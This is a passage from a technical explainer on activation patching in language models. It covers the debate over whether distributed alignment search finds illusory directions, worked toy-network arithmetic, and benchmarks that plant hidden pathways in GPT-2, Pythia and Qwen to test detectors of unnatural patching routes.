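The researchers first tried removing any part of the learned direction that later components cannot read. For an MLP layer, the null space of W₂ identifies this part exactly. The residual stream after layer 8 has no such null space, because the later heads together read every direction, so the researchers used the three name movers as a stand-in. These heads' query matrices, which determine where they attend, together read 192 of the 768 dimensions. A random direction would have about half its length in those dimensions, but the learned direction had 91%. Removing the rest lowered the decrease only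 from 140.7% to 127.5%.

They also checked both ends of the route. At the receiving end, the learned direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction calculated from the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. At the sending end, they measured what every head and MLP layer adds along the learned direction, and only the S-inhibition heads' contributions depended on the order of the names. The MLP direction fails this test, because patching it makes the layer write to the position direction in the residual stream, which the layer doesn't do on ordinary prompts. Finally, they looked at passages of web text where the residual stream direction was strongly active, to see whether it had a similar role outside the task.

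These checks make a good case that the model uses the residual stream direction, but they depended on an unusually well-studied task. The researchers already knew which heads send the position signal and which receive it, mostly from patching whole components. For a new behaviour, it is easy to remove the null-space part of an MLP direction and to patch the whole layer, but tracing both ends of the route requires already knowing much of the circuit.

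The residual stream at a token position is a bottleneck only for that position. Nothing an earlier component writes at the last token can bypass a patch there, but later heads can still read from other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz found residual stream directions that changed the output at places where patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, and they came largely from shifts in attention. Searching in the residual stream avoids the large null space of an MLP layer, but the learned direction still needs a control.

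## The dispute over whether this is an illusion

In January 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, the inventors of DAS, responded with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept the algebra of null and dormant directions and agree that the effect will be common in MLP layers, but they object to calling it an illusion. In their view, a patch that works this way reveals a fact about how the network represents information. They also think the experiments on GPT-2 are weak evidence that the effect matters in real models.

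The two sides overlap. The five people who wrote the original DAS paper also wrote the reply, with two others. One of them, Atticus Geiger, also co-authored the version of the criticized paper that Makelov and colleagues published at ICLR 2024. That version still has "illusion" in its title, a word the reply rejects.

### The null-space test and the good direction

Makelov and colleagues' main test is to remove the null-space part of a learned direction and see whether most of the effect disappears. Wu and colleagues tried this on the toy network with hidden units (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). Its third unit carries the signal, so the good direction is (0, 0, 1). It splits into two parts:

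(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The output weights map (0, −0.4, 0.8) to zero, so only (0, 0.4, 0.2) can affect the output. Patching from the run on 5 into the run on 1 along the whole direction gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues patched along (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone:

difference between the runs = (5, 0, 5) − (1, 0, 1) = (4, 0, 4)

projection of the difference = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8

patched hidden units = (1, 0, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (1, 0.32, 1.16)

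output = 2 × 0.32 + 1.16 = 1.8

The output should have risen by 4 but rose by only 0.8. Wu and colleagues conclude that the direction Makelov and colleagues treat as the real one would fail the test.

But the calculation skips a step. The patching formula, b + (v·a − v·b)v, replaces a projection correctly only if v has length one. If v has length L, the patch moves the activation only L² of the way. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, so the patch covered only 20% of the distance. Scaled to unit length, the vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the result is

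patched hidden units = (1, 0, 1) + (4/√5) × (0, 2, 1)/√5 = (1, 1.6, 1.8)

output = 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5

The good direction passes. Scaling both parts to unit length, as the original code does, makes the apparent illusion vanish. Wu and colleagues mention this scaling in a footnote but write that it makes the illusion even larger.

Unfortunately for Makelov and colleagues, the illusory direction passes as well:

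| Direction patched | Output, whole direction | Output, null-space part removed, unscaled | Output, null-space part removed, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Illusory: (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The toy network's output is a single number, so it depends on the hidden layer only through the direction (0, 2, 1). Removing the null-space part of any other direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1), and patching along that multiple, scaled to unit length, transfers everything that can affect the output. The test can separate good directions from bad ones only if the next matrix's output depends on many directions, some of which may be dormant. The down-projection in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs, so the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% in MLP layer 8 is still informative.

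Wu and colleagues therefore no longer have a counterexample, and Makelov and colleagues can no longer use the toy network to illustrate their test. Another check from Makelov and colleagues does even worse on this network. It compares how widely the activations spread along the two parts of a direction and treats a much wider spread along the null-space part as suspicious. In the toy network, the spread along the null-space part is 2 times as wide as along the other part for the good direction, but only 1.2 times as wide for the illusory one.

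Something of the objection survives, though. Write p for the null-space part of a direction and r for the rest. Wu and colleagues show that the patch changes the layer's output by

(p·(a − b) + r·(a − b)) W₂r

The term with p is the contribution from differences that W₂ ignores. In the toy network, it supplies 80% of the effect for the good direction and 60% for the illusory one. A large contribution from the null space, such as the 84% implied for MLP layer 8, therefore doesn't show that a direction is illusory. The stronger evidence for an illusion is that the effect shrank after a properly scaled removal, that patching the whole layer did not reproduce the effect, and that a layer with random weights also produced it.

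### Whether 4.2% is a failure to find anything

Wu and colleagues also doubt that DAS found anything in MLP layer 8. Patching the learned direction made the model predict the other name only 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 small completes about 92% of these prompts correctly. In their earlier study of Alpaca, interchange accuracy was around 85% even on prompts unlike those used in training. They interpret the 4.2% result as "a failure to find any relevant structure". If they are right, nobody using their measure would have been misled.

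They distrust the figure of 46.7% because it is a ratio. Suppose a model is almost undecided between two names and gives "Mary" a probability of 0.505. The logit difference is then ln(0.505/0.495), or about 0.02. A patch that lowers the probability to 0.5025 halves the logit difference, a 50% decrease, yet the model behaves practically as before. The decrease could get arbitrarily close to 100% without changing the model's preferred answer.

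This warning about the measure is fair, but GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a much higher probability than "John" on this task. Its average logit difference of 3.3 corresponds to a 96% probability for "Mary" if we consider only the two names. Reducing the difference by 46.7%, to 1.76, lowers that probability to 85%. The probability of "John" therefore rises from about 4% to about 15%, a substantial change even though "Mary" remains more likely.

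The best evidence for counting partial contributions comes from Wu and colleagues' own experiments. They repeated the search for the name-position direction in GPT-2 small, training on 200 pairs of prompts and testing on a sentence template that DAS had not seen. The accuracy was 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the neurons of MLP layer 8, close to the original 74.8% and 4.2%. They also followed the signal through layer 8 at the last token:

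| Where they patched one learned direction | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering layer 8 | 11% |
| Output of the attention layer | 48% |
| Residual stream leaving layer 8 | 69% |

Most of the signal thus seems to enter through attention, as Wang and colleagues had found by patching whole heads. Two of the S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10, are in this layer. But when Wu and colleagues searched each head in the layer separately, accuracy was 0% for every head. Searching 8.6 and 8.10 together still gave an accuracy below 20%. When the researchers searched all the heads but one, accuracy fell most if the omitted head was 8.6 or 8.10, so both clearly matter.

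Head 9.9, one of the three name movers, also scored 0% by itself when they searched it for the name it copies. By the standard they apply to the MLP layer, a researcher would have dismissed some of the best-documented heads in the circuit. Wu and colleagues take these results to mean that processing is distributed across the heads. Distributed processing also makes accuracy a poor measure of a single component, because accuracy registers only effects large enough to change the model's top answer.

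Wu and colleagues conclude that MLP layer 8 carries hardly any position information, and Makelov and colleagues agree that it does not take part in the task. They disagree about whether a researcher could have concluded otherwise. A researcher who relied on the logit difference might have added the layer to the circuit, but one who relied on accuracy would have ignored the direction. Reporting both measures would show that the patch has a moderate effect that seldom changes the answer, though the researcher would still have to find out how the effect arises.

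In the reply by Wu and colleagues, a learned direction in the layer's neurons reached 4% accuracy, but directions in the layer's output reached 0%, even though the neurons can influence the rest of the model only through that output. A null space would explain the gap, because patching the neurons could then produce outputs that the layer does not normally write. When Wu and colleagues used the later version of DAS, which also learns how many coordinates to swap, accuracy in the neurons fell to 1% at most, while the residual stream still reached 61%. The differences at this layer are small and come from a single model, so they are only suggestive.

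### Directions trained on one pair of facts

The factual recall experiment is harder to dismiss on accuracy grounds, because its patches did change the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues chose 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, covering eight relations such as the city where a landmark stands. For each pair, they used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer at the subject's last token that would change one fact's answer to the other's.

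In many layers, patching such a direction changed the answer. Removing the null-space part of the direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP activation barely changed the logit difference between the two answers. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part, but only about 0.4 with the rest.

Wu and colleagues reply that nobody should use DAS this way. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that because DAS fits parameters to data, its users should train it on many examples and test it on others. They also consider the hypothesis trivial, because it was only that the model should return the answer from the other prompt, and many directions could make a model do that. They expect that the directions would not work for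 any other facts.

They are right that this experiment provides little evidence about DAS as they recommend using it. But it shows that a perfect score on the training pair is no evidence that a layer stores a fact, which matters for other methods that change one fact at a time. The conference version, with Geiger as co-author, moves partway towards their position by warning about overfitting to small datasets.

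The objection does not apply to the indirect object task, because the 46.7% comes from held-out prompts and overfitting to particular sentences cannot explain it. Wu and colleagues argue that the effect in this task was too small and that the factual recall test was too easy. Neither experiment combines a large effect on the model's answers with a proper test on new examples, so the original paper does not show that the illusion can persist when both conditions are met.

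### Useful directions can overlap with the null space

The reply's most general argument is that there is no reason to expect a good representation to lie entirely outside the null space, the set of directions that the next matrix maps to zero. Inputs cause a layer's activations to vary in some directions, and nothing in training forces these to be perpendicular to the null space. Wu and colleagues call the overlap "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". They argue that to learn how a network computes something, we should study the variation that inputs produce, even where part of it has no further effect.

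The geometry is as they describe, but the null-space test does not require a direction to avoid the null space. Suppose v points exactly along a − b, the difference between the activations on the two prompts, and let D be the length of that difference. Patching along v then replaces b with a completely, so the layer's output changes by W₂(a − b). Now remove the null-space part of v and scale the remainder r to unit length. The output changes by

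(r·(a − b)/|r|) × W₂r/|r| = D × W₂r = W₂(a − b)

because r·(a − b) equals D|r|². The effect is the same, however much of v lay in the null space. A direction that matches the natural difference between the prompts always passes. The direction in MLP layer 8 failed because its null-space part and its remaining part vary by very different amounts between the prompts, and patching carries the variation of one over to the other.

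Wu and colleagues also write that interchange interventions, by construction, stay within the set of activations that real inputs produce. This is true when the experimenter patches a whole activation, but it may not hold for a single direction, because the patched activation then combines parts of two runs. In the toy network, inputs always produce hidden activations of the form (x, 0, x). Patching the illusory direction gives (3, 2, 1) and patching the good direction gives (1, 0, 5), neither of which any input produces. An unusual activation is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that the patch used the wrong route.

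They also object to the plots in which Makelov and colleagues show how activations spread along the two parts of the learned direction. They cite a 2023 study of GPT-2 XL by Huang and colleagues, which found that neurons whose activations correlated strongly with a concept could have little or no causal effect on it. Such plots alone could not establish a causal claim, but the case against the MLP direction also rests on interventions.

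### Rotating the toy network

So far, everyone has taken for granted that the third unit of the toy network is the real route. Wu and colleagues question even this. The network's hidden layer is a list of three numbers, and one can describe the same activations with three other coordinates. If one of the new coordinates lies along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the illusory direction, and another along (−1, 1, 0)/√2, the network computes

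output = x − x + x

In these coordinates, the network sends its input to the output by three routes, one with a negative sign. Patching the first coordinate from the run on 5 into the run on 1 gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and patching the third gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. The input appears to have two equally good representations. Wu and colleagues call this multiple abstraction, meaning that more than one high-level description correctly matches the network.

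Makelov and colleagues had already noticed the problem and chose a rotation that makes it more striking. Their new coordinates lie along (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3. The table gives each coordinate's value on input x and its weight in the output.

| Coordinate | Original value | Original weight | Original role | Rotated value | Rotated weight | Rotated role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
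| First | x | 0 | Null | 0.71x | 1.41 | Carries the signal |
| Second | 0 | 2 | Dormant | −1.22x | 0 | Null |
| Third | x | 1 | Carries the signal | 0 | 1.73 | Dormant |

The old illusory direction now carries the signal by itself. The old third unit is now a mixture of the new null and dormant coordinates, the combination that produces an illusion. Only the coordinates have changed, so the network still gives the same output for every input. Nothing inside the toy network makes one set of coordinates more real than the other.

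Makelov and colleagues answer that real models have boundaries that the toy network lacks. In the indirect object task, a rotation that swapped the roles would have to mix the activity of the S-inhibition heads, which write the signal, with the activity of neurons in MLP layer 8. Heads seem to handle most manipulation of the text in the prompt, while MLP layers seem more involved in recalling facts and common word pairs. An explanation that mixes the two would be more complicated and harder to justify.

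This answers the rotation argument for the model as a whole, but one can still choose different coordinates within the MLP layer. The sum and difference of the null and dormant directions then look like two position signals that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out this interpretation, and that explanations in terms of whole components do not automatically take precedence over those in terms of directions.

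They still think cancelling signals are unlikely, because two strong features should rarely cancel almost exactly, and because DAS found an effective direction even in a layer with random weights.

Models contain some components that oppose each other, such as the name mover heads and negative name mover heads, but these cancel only partly, and researchers can observe each head's output on an ordinary prompt. The supposed signals in MLP layer 8 cancel before leaving the layer, so they have no downstream effect on ordinary prompts.

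### Maps that can match any algorithm

A rotation is a very limited way to redescribe a layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this limit. They replaced the rotation in DAS with an alignment map, which can be any function that assigns new coordinates to activations and can be exactly reversed. They then proved that some such map will make any network match any algorithm for its task, with perfect interchange accuracy, if five conditions hold:

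1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to arrange the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, if every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input. A sufficiently flexible map can then convert the activation into the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After the swap, it can send the new combination of values to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm would give. The network only has to give each input a different activation and be able to produce every answer.

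Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using small reversible neural networks. On the task of judging whether two pairs of objects match, rotations were much less accurate in the last layer of a trained network than in earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network holds the two equality judgements. The flexible maps were nearly perfect in every layer, so accuracy no longer indicated a location. They reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights.

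The indirect object experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order of the names. The mapping to this algorithm was 100% accurate for models of every size with random weights. These models cannot do the task at all, so they do not even satisfy the theorem's last condition. Pythia-410M began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. Rotations were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

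In practice, the maps never got much above 50% accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first of the four objects, probably because the maps were too small. Accuracy was also low when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another. They compare the perfect map in the theorem to extreme overfitting, because it needs complete information about the network and its activations.

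These results undermine one of the reply's premises. Wu and colleagues wrote that at 100% interchange accuracy, the hypothesis is a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the interventions tested. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on networks that had learned nothing. The score is meaningful only if the map is restricted, as it is in DAS, which allows only rotations.

But restricting the maps to rotations does not settle the dispute in favour of DAS. The direction in MLP layer 8 was found with a rotation and kept its effect on new names, a test that the flexible maps failed. Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that rotations, like the flexible maps, can add something the model lacks. The results for rotations followed the model's progress in training more closely, but Sutter and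 colleagues say that they cannot formally justify preferring rotations.

### Two meanings of "explanation"

Philosophers have faced a similar problem. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and others proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the steps of the computation. Critics responded with "triviality arguments" that, with enough freedom in the mapping, almost anything would count as carrying out almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) also requires the mapping to preserve the effects of interventions, and asks which mappings to allow.

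They give an example with two circuits of logic gates. The first checks whether inputs 1 and 2 match, checks whether inputs 3 and 4 match, and outputs whether the two results agree. The second has a gate that checks inputs 1 and 2 but none for inputs 3 and 4, and its answer gate computes the same output from all four inputs. The second circuit's two gates agree exactly when inputs 3 and 4 match, so one can translate it into the first circuit, including interventions. Changing the "missing" gate then means changing the answer gate in a way that depends on the gate for inputs 1 and 2.

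On this view, both descriptions are correct, and the choice between them depends on which interventions one treats as basic. Wu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the toy network. They want an explanation to predict what the network will do under a specified set of interventions, so they consider two descriptions that predict the same results equally good. Makelov and colleagues want to know which parts of the network produce its behavior when nobody intervenes. They admit that they have no general definition of a true explanation in this sense, and rely instead on evidence about the circuit.

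Much of the dispute does not depend on this choice. Both sides accept that patching a mixture of null and dormant directions can change the output, that many MLP layers probably contain such mixtures, and that MLP layer 8 contributes little to the indirect object task. The arithmetic also shows that the scaled null-space test cannot separate the two directions in the toy network. How large an effect must be to count as a finding is a practical question of measurement, and the results for single heads show that accuracy alone is too strict a measure.

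The remaining question is whether to call the direction in MLP layer 8 an illusion or a discovery about latent structure. Geiger and colleagues suggest approaching such questions through generalization and prediction, which is a reasonable way to decide. If the layer passed on the position signal, replacing its whole activation should have moved the model towards the other name, but doing so slightly strengthened the original preference. Both the description with two cancelling signals and the simpler claim that the layer passes on almost no signal predict this result. The extra detail in the first description helps only to predict what happens when an experimenter patches one of the two signals without the other. That is useful for steering the model, but "illusion" is the better word if the aim is to understand how GPT-2 small normally chooses between "Mary" and "John".

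## How often patches use unnatural routes, and how to detect them

The dispute over MLP layer 8 was about one direction in one small model, so it left open how often patches change the output by a route the model does not normally use, and how a researcher could recognise such a patch. The underlying problem is that an intervention can put a model in a state that no input produces. Training shapes the model's response only to states that occur in training, so its response to any other state may have little to do with its normal behaviour.

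### Why a patched activation can be unnatural

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and three colleagues show how easily a patch can produce an unnatural activation. Suppose activations have two entries, and every natural activation for some class of inputs lies within a circle of radius r around the origin. The activations (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge. A patch that takes the first entry from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle.

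Grant and colleagues prove that almost any shape has this problem. Patching single entries is safe only if the natural activations include every combination of the values their entries take. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. For example, if two neurons are never highly active together, patching one of them can make both highly active at once. But the proof shows only that some pairs of activations cause the problem. If the activations were spread evenly over the circle's area, about one random pair in ten would give a point outside it.

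Patching a whole activation inserts one that the model computed in an ordinary run, but the surrounding activations come from a different run, so later layers may receive a combination that never occurs without patching.

Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three methods. The first was mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input. The second was a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features. The third was the later version of DAS. They compared the resulting activations with the natural ones they were supposed to match, using the earth mover's distance. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, it was larger than the distance between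 sets of natural activations. They tested only one or two settings of each method and stress that the result does not make any method's conclusions wrong.

### When it matters

Some departures from the natural range are harmless. If the unusual part of an activation lies in the null space of the next weight matrix, that matrix removes it. If a later layer responds only to a feature's sign, an unusual size makes no difference.

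The harmful departures activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are silent on natural inputs. Their example is a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Its activation has four entries, which feed three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two inputs. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the two classes' average activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B activation.

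| | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second input | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

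Both patches turn B into A, so a researcher would count both as successes. But the first works entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates.

As confirmation, Grant and colleagues move the first patched activation to the nearest point between the two class A activations, and the effect disappears. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the nearest point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), has a score of 0, so the network would not assign it to class A either. The correction also removes the effect of the second patch, which used unit 1 just as a class A input does.

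A hidden pathway can also cause trouble later. In an extended version of the example, a signal from the context favours a third class, C. After the first patch, the network switches to C once this signal exceeds 0.75. With the example's natural activations, it never switches to C while the signal is below 1.25. Testing the patch only with weak signals would not reveal this difference.

Whether a departure is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a computational pathway" that does something from finding "the computational pathway". The first patch supports the weaker claim, that the researcher has found "a" pathway, because unit 3 can produce the answer A.

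### Training patches to look natural

DAS normally rewards a direction only for changing the output as the hypothesis predicts. Grant and colleagues add a term, the counterfactual latent loss, that also rewards patched activations for resembling natural ones. If a patch is meant to produce the state for a plural noun in the past tense, the target h* is the average natural activation for plural nouns in the past tense. For a patched activation ĥ,

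added loss = ½|ĥ − h*|² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

where cos is the cosine similarity. A weight ε sets how much this term counts relative to the usual one.

With a small ε, DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model produced more natural activations and kept its interchange accuracy. In a small artificial network with ten classes, a version applied only to the learned directions lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, also without losing accuracy. This version also did better when the researchers trained the directions on some classes and tested them on others with different spacing.

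The method needs natural examples of every combination of values that a patch might produce, so the researchers had to generate extra inputs. They also caution that smaller departures may still be harmful, and they had no principled way to distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones.

### Planting hidden pathways

Testing whether any method can distinguish natural from unnatural routes requires patches whose route is known. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such patches by planting hidden pathways in four trained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used an agreement task, in which "The keys near the cabinet" should lead to "are" rather than "is", and a gender task, in which "The king from Paris said that" should lead to "he" rather than "she".

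They patched the residual stream at the subject or at the last token, and planted the pathways in an MLP layer two or four layers later. A planted unit computes

activity = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to that MLP layer at the last token and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. Suppose u·x never exceeds 5 on these prompts and has a standard deviation of 2. With a margin of half a standard deviation, b is 6. The unit is then silent on every benchmark prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. If a patch raises u·x to 8, the unit's activity is 2, or one standard deviation, which is enough to shift the logit difference by about 3.

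Each modified model contained 24 such units. Half used directions in which x varies a lot, so a patch could activate them by pushing an ordinary feature too far. The other half used directions in which x hardly varies, much like the dormant directions in GPT-2 small. The planted signal reached the output in one of four ways:

- silent: through new units that do nothing else
- hijack: through one existing neuron
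- distributed: through 64 existing neurons
- in-range: through 128 existing neurons, none of which may leave the range of values it takes on natural prompts

The study covered 1,405,500 interventions, including some on unmodified models. In the models with planted pathways, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to test whether an intervention depended on them. They call an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer but the answer reverses when the pathways are off. An intervention is pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the margin between the two answers. For example, if a patch makes the model favour "she" by a margin of 3 with the pathways on and "he" by 1 with them off, it is a wrong-mechanism success. If the model still favours "she" by 1 with them off, the patch is only pathway-dominated.

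The interventions included ordinary patches of the whole activation, mean-difference patches at up to five times normal strength, and several kinds of DAS, including one trained with the pathways present. Many were deliberately extreme, so the overall rate at which interventions succeeded through the wrong mechanism means little.

### Distance at the patched site

An obvious check is to measure how far a patched activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural activation and the local-PCA distance, which is the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest ones. They also tried the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to departures in directions where natural activations vary less. Grant and colleagues proposed a fourth test, which adds the unnatural part of a patched activation to other natural activations and checks whether their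 outputs change.

They scored each check by its AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for backup heads. Here it is the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success scores as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range over models and tasks. It groups the three other pathway types as "visible" because they push individual units outside their natural range.

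| Check | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Adding the unnatural part elsewhere | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after a local projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

At best, the first two checks did little better than chance. On the gender task they did worse than chance in every model, because patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the right one. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger change.

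These distances look more useful when failed interventions are included, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.84 for identifying pathway-dominated interventions. But researchers draw conclusions from successful patches, and the distances cannot separate the pathway-dominated ones from the rest within that group.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. It labels a flagged patch harmful if the effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in score. The threshold of 2 is doubtful unless the distances are rescaled, because Mahalanobis distances grow with the number of entries in the activation. An ordinary activation with 768 normally distributed entries has a distance of about 28.

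*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) defends its interventions on Gemma 3 by showing that they barely changed the direction and length of the activations. Its better argument is that changes of similar size at other token positions did not have the same effect. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but it cannot exclude a hidden pathway that starts at the one position that mattered. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) goes further by training a model of natural activations that can move altered activations closer to natural ones. This corrects only the patched site, so effects in later layers still need a separate test.

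### Clamping later neurons

Liu and Chen therefore look downstream. Their measure, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), works as follows:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Apply the patch and note which answer the model now prefers, and by how much.
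3. Repeat the patched run, but clamp every later neuron to the range recorded for that answer. A neuron above its range gets the highest permitted value, and one below it gets the lowest.
4. Divide the loss in the answer's margin by the median margin on natural prompts.

If the patched model favours "she" by 3, the clamped model favours "he" by 1 and the median natural margin is 4, then HPC is (3 + 1)/4 = 1. If the patch used only normal activity, clamping changes little and HPC is close to zero. A departure in the null space also gives an HPC of zero, because it never reaches the later neurons. HPC can be calculated without knowing where the pathways are.

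On the visible pathways, HPC's AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model. These scores are high partly by construction. A newly added silent unit has a natural range of exactly zero, so clamping it to that range switches it off, which is nearly the same operation used to define a wrong-mechanism success. Liu and Chen therefore treat the visible pathways as a sanity check.

In-range pathways are the most important test of HPC, and it often fails to detect them. For example, two neurons may each vary between 0 and 1 on natural prompts without ever being high together. If a patch sets both to 0.9, each is within its range, so clamping does not change them. On in-range pathways, HPC's AUROC was only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.94 for agreement but 0.54 for gender.

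A variant first moves each later layer's activity to the nearest point on a flat surface fitted through similar natural activity, which can correct unusual combinations. It scored 0.73 to 0.85 in the Pythia models and on the Qwen agreement task, but only 0.48 on the Qwen gender task, where none of the checks tested was reliable.

Individual results can also change with the hardware. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and some AUROCs changed by up to 0.21. They therefore rely on averages over many experiments.

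### DAS takes the planted route

The benchmark also shows how often an optimiser relies on a hidden pathway when one is available. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that contained such a pathway, and the table gives the share of successes that were pathway-dominated.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, visible pathways | 90–95% | 81–91% | 86–97% | 95–100% |
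| Agreement, visible pathways | 0–7% | 17–26% | 46–47% | 47–76% |
| Gender, in-range pathways | 17% | 16% | 6% | 25% |
| Agreement, in-range pathways | 7% | 18% | 14% | 38% |

On the gender task, when visible pathways were available, 81–100% of successful patches worked mainly through them. DAS used these pathways less for agreement, where the model's own signal is stronger, though the share rose in the larger models. It used in-range pathways much less than visible ones, so the pathways that are hardest to detect were also harder to exploit.

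A sound direction that DAS learned without the pathways present can still activate them if it is patched at more than normal strength. When Liu and Chen took directions learned on the unmodified Pythia models and patched them at up to four times normal strength, visible pathways dominated 39–63% of the successful gender patches.

Restricted DAS bans the direction that DAS found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions in which the patched activations vary most. If the natural signal lies in these directions, any success must come from elsewhere. On the gender task with visible pathways, restricted DAS still changed the answer on 12–26% of examples in GPT-2 small, and all of these successes were pathway-dominated. On agreement in the Pythia models, only 20–51% of successes were pathway-dominated, which suggests that the natural signal extends beyond the banned directions. Success with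 restricted DAS is therefore a reason to suspect a hidden route, but doesn't prove there is one.

For GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen also tried adding a penalty during training for unnatural activity in later layers. With visible pathways on the gender task, the penalty cut the share of ordinary DAS successes that were pathway-dominated from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix restricted DAS, where 92–100% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated.

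### Models with nothing planted

Liu and Chen deliberately built hidden pathways into the models they tested, made them strong, and placed them just beyond the range of natural activity, so these percentages don't estimate how common such pathways are in ordinary models. Training might produce far fewer hidden pathways, or weaker or different ones.

They therefore applied HPC to the four models without any planted pathways, and added the indirect object task. They measured the share of successful interventions with an HPC above 1, which means that clamping removes more than a typical natural margin. For whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, this share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models and zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

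Restricted DAS gave mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, with the direction DAS had found and one of the main directions banned, it succeeded 2,232 times across the three tasks, and HPC never exceeded 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same method succeeded on only 6% of agreement examples, but HPC exceeded 1 in 49 of those 154 successes (32%). With four main directions banned instead of one, HPC exceeded 1 in 47 of 155 successes (30%). On the gender task, it did so in 10 of 71 successes with one main direction banned and 8 of 69 with four.

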